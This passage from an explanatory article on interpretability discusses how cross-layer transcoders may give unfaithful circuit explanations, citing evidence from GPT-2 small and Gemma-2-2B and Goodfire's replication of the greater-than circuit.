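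For modular circuits, interventions are a more relevant test than predictions on new inputs, though a commenter on the original post said he cared about unfaithful circuits only where they got those predictions wrong. Even if the transcoder's outputs are always right, its version of the circuit can respond differently to an edit than the real network does. If we erase the exclusive ors after the first layer, the real network can no longer compute the answer. In the transcoder's version, the first layer has already written the answer, so the same edit would change nothing.

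The training objective penalises the shortcut only lightly, because the penalty on an active feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. Ignoring other details of the penalty, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a penalty of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine separate features that each write one of those vectors have a total penalty of 9. Once an early feature is active, having it also write the results of later steps adds little to the penalty.

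Real models show signs of this. In a transcoder for GPT-2 small, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions came from layers 0 and 1 when the graphs used a cross-layer transcoder, but were spread fairly evenly across layers when they used per-layer transcoders.

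The two methods can also support different explanations. When Gemma continues the MIT software licence with "sell", per-layer transcoders find features for lists of present-tense verbs, which work alongside more specific features for words about selling. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to these features and suggests instead that the model recites the licence from memory.

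This is good evidence that the cross-layer dictionary missed something useful, but it is one example, and nobody knows Gemma's true circuit. The per-layer transcoders could be adding steps that Gemma doesn't perform. The toy result may not scale, because a lookup table that is easy with 16 inputs could be impossible for a language model. The abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, calls the evidence from language models preliminary.

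Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee the same mechanism, which is why they check graphs with interventions. In one of their examples, per-layer transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version hides this. Other transcoders can have the same problem. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses the absolute value of a number, which two neurons can compute exactly, to show that transcoders can match a layer's output through a different mechanism.

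The critics think the most promising remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that nine vectors would incur a penalty of 9, but they had not tested it. A commenter who briefly tried it on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The remedy may need more work, or the original penalty may not be the main cause.

### A known circuit as a check

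Researchers can also test a dictionary on a circuit already studied by other methods. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found neurons that compare years, lowering the logits of years before the start date and raising the logits of years after it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

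The match was partial. Several influential features promote later years and respond to larger numbers in ordinary text. But one of the strongest mostly promotes years above 60, almost regardless of the start date, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Other features are narrow. One contributes only when the start date is between 6 and 14, and another only when it is 11. Some features have no obvious role in the comparison, such as one that promotes even numbers after odd ones.

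The experiment can't show that the narrow features are evidence of unfaithfulness, although they resemble the lookup table in the toy network. Goodfire chose all the features from a single prompt whose start date was 11, which favours features specific to 11, and measured each feature's effect on the logits in isolation. Choosing features over many start dates would be a fairer test. Running per-layer transcoders on the same prompts would then show whether the narrow features come from GPT-2 or from the cross-layer dictionary.
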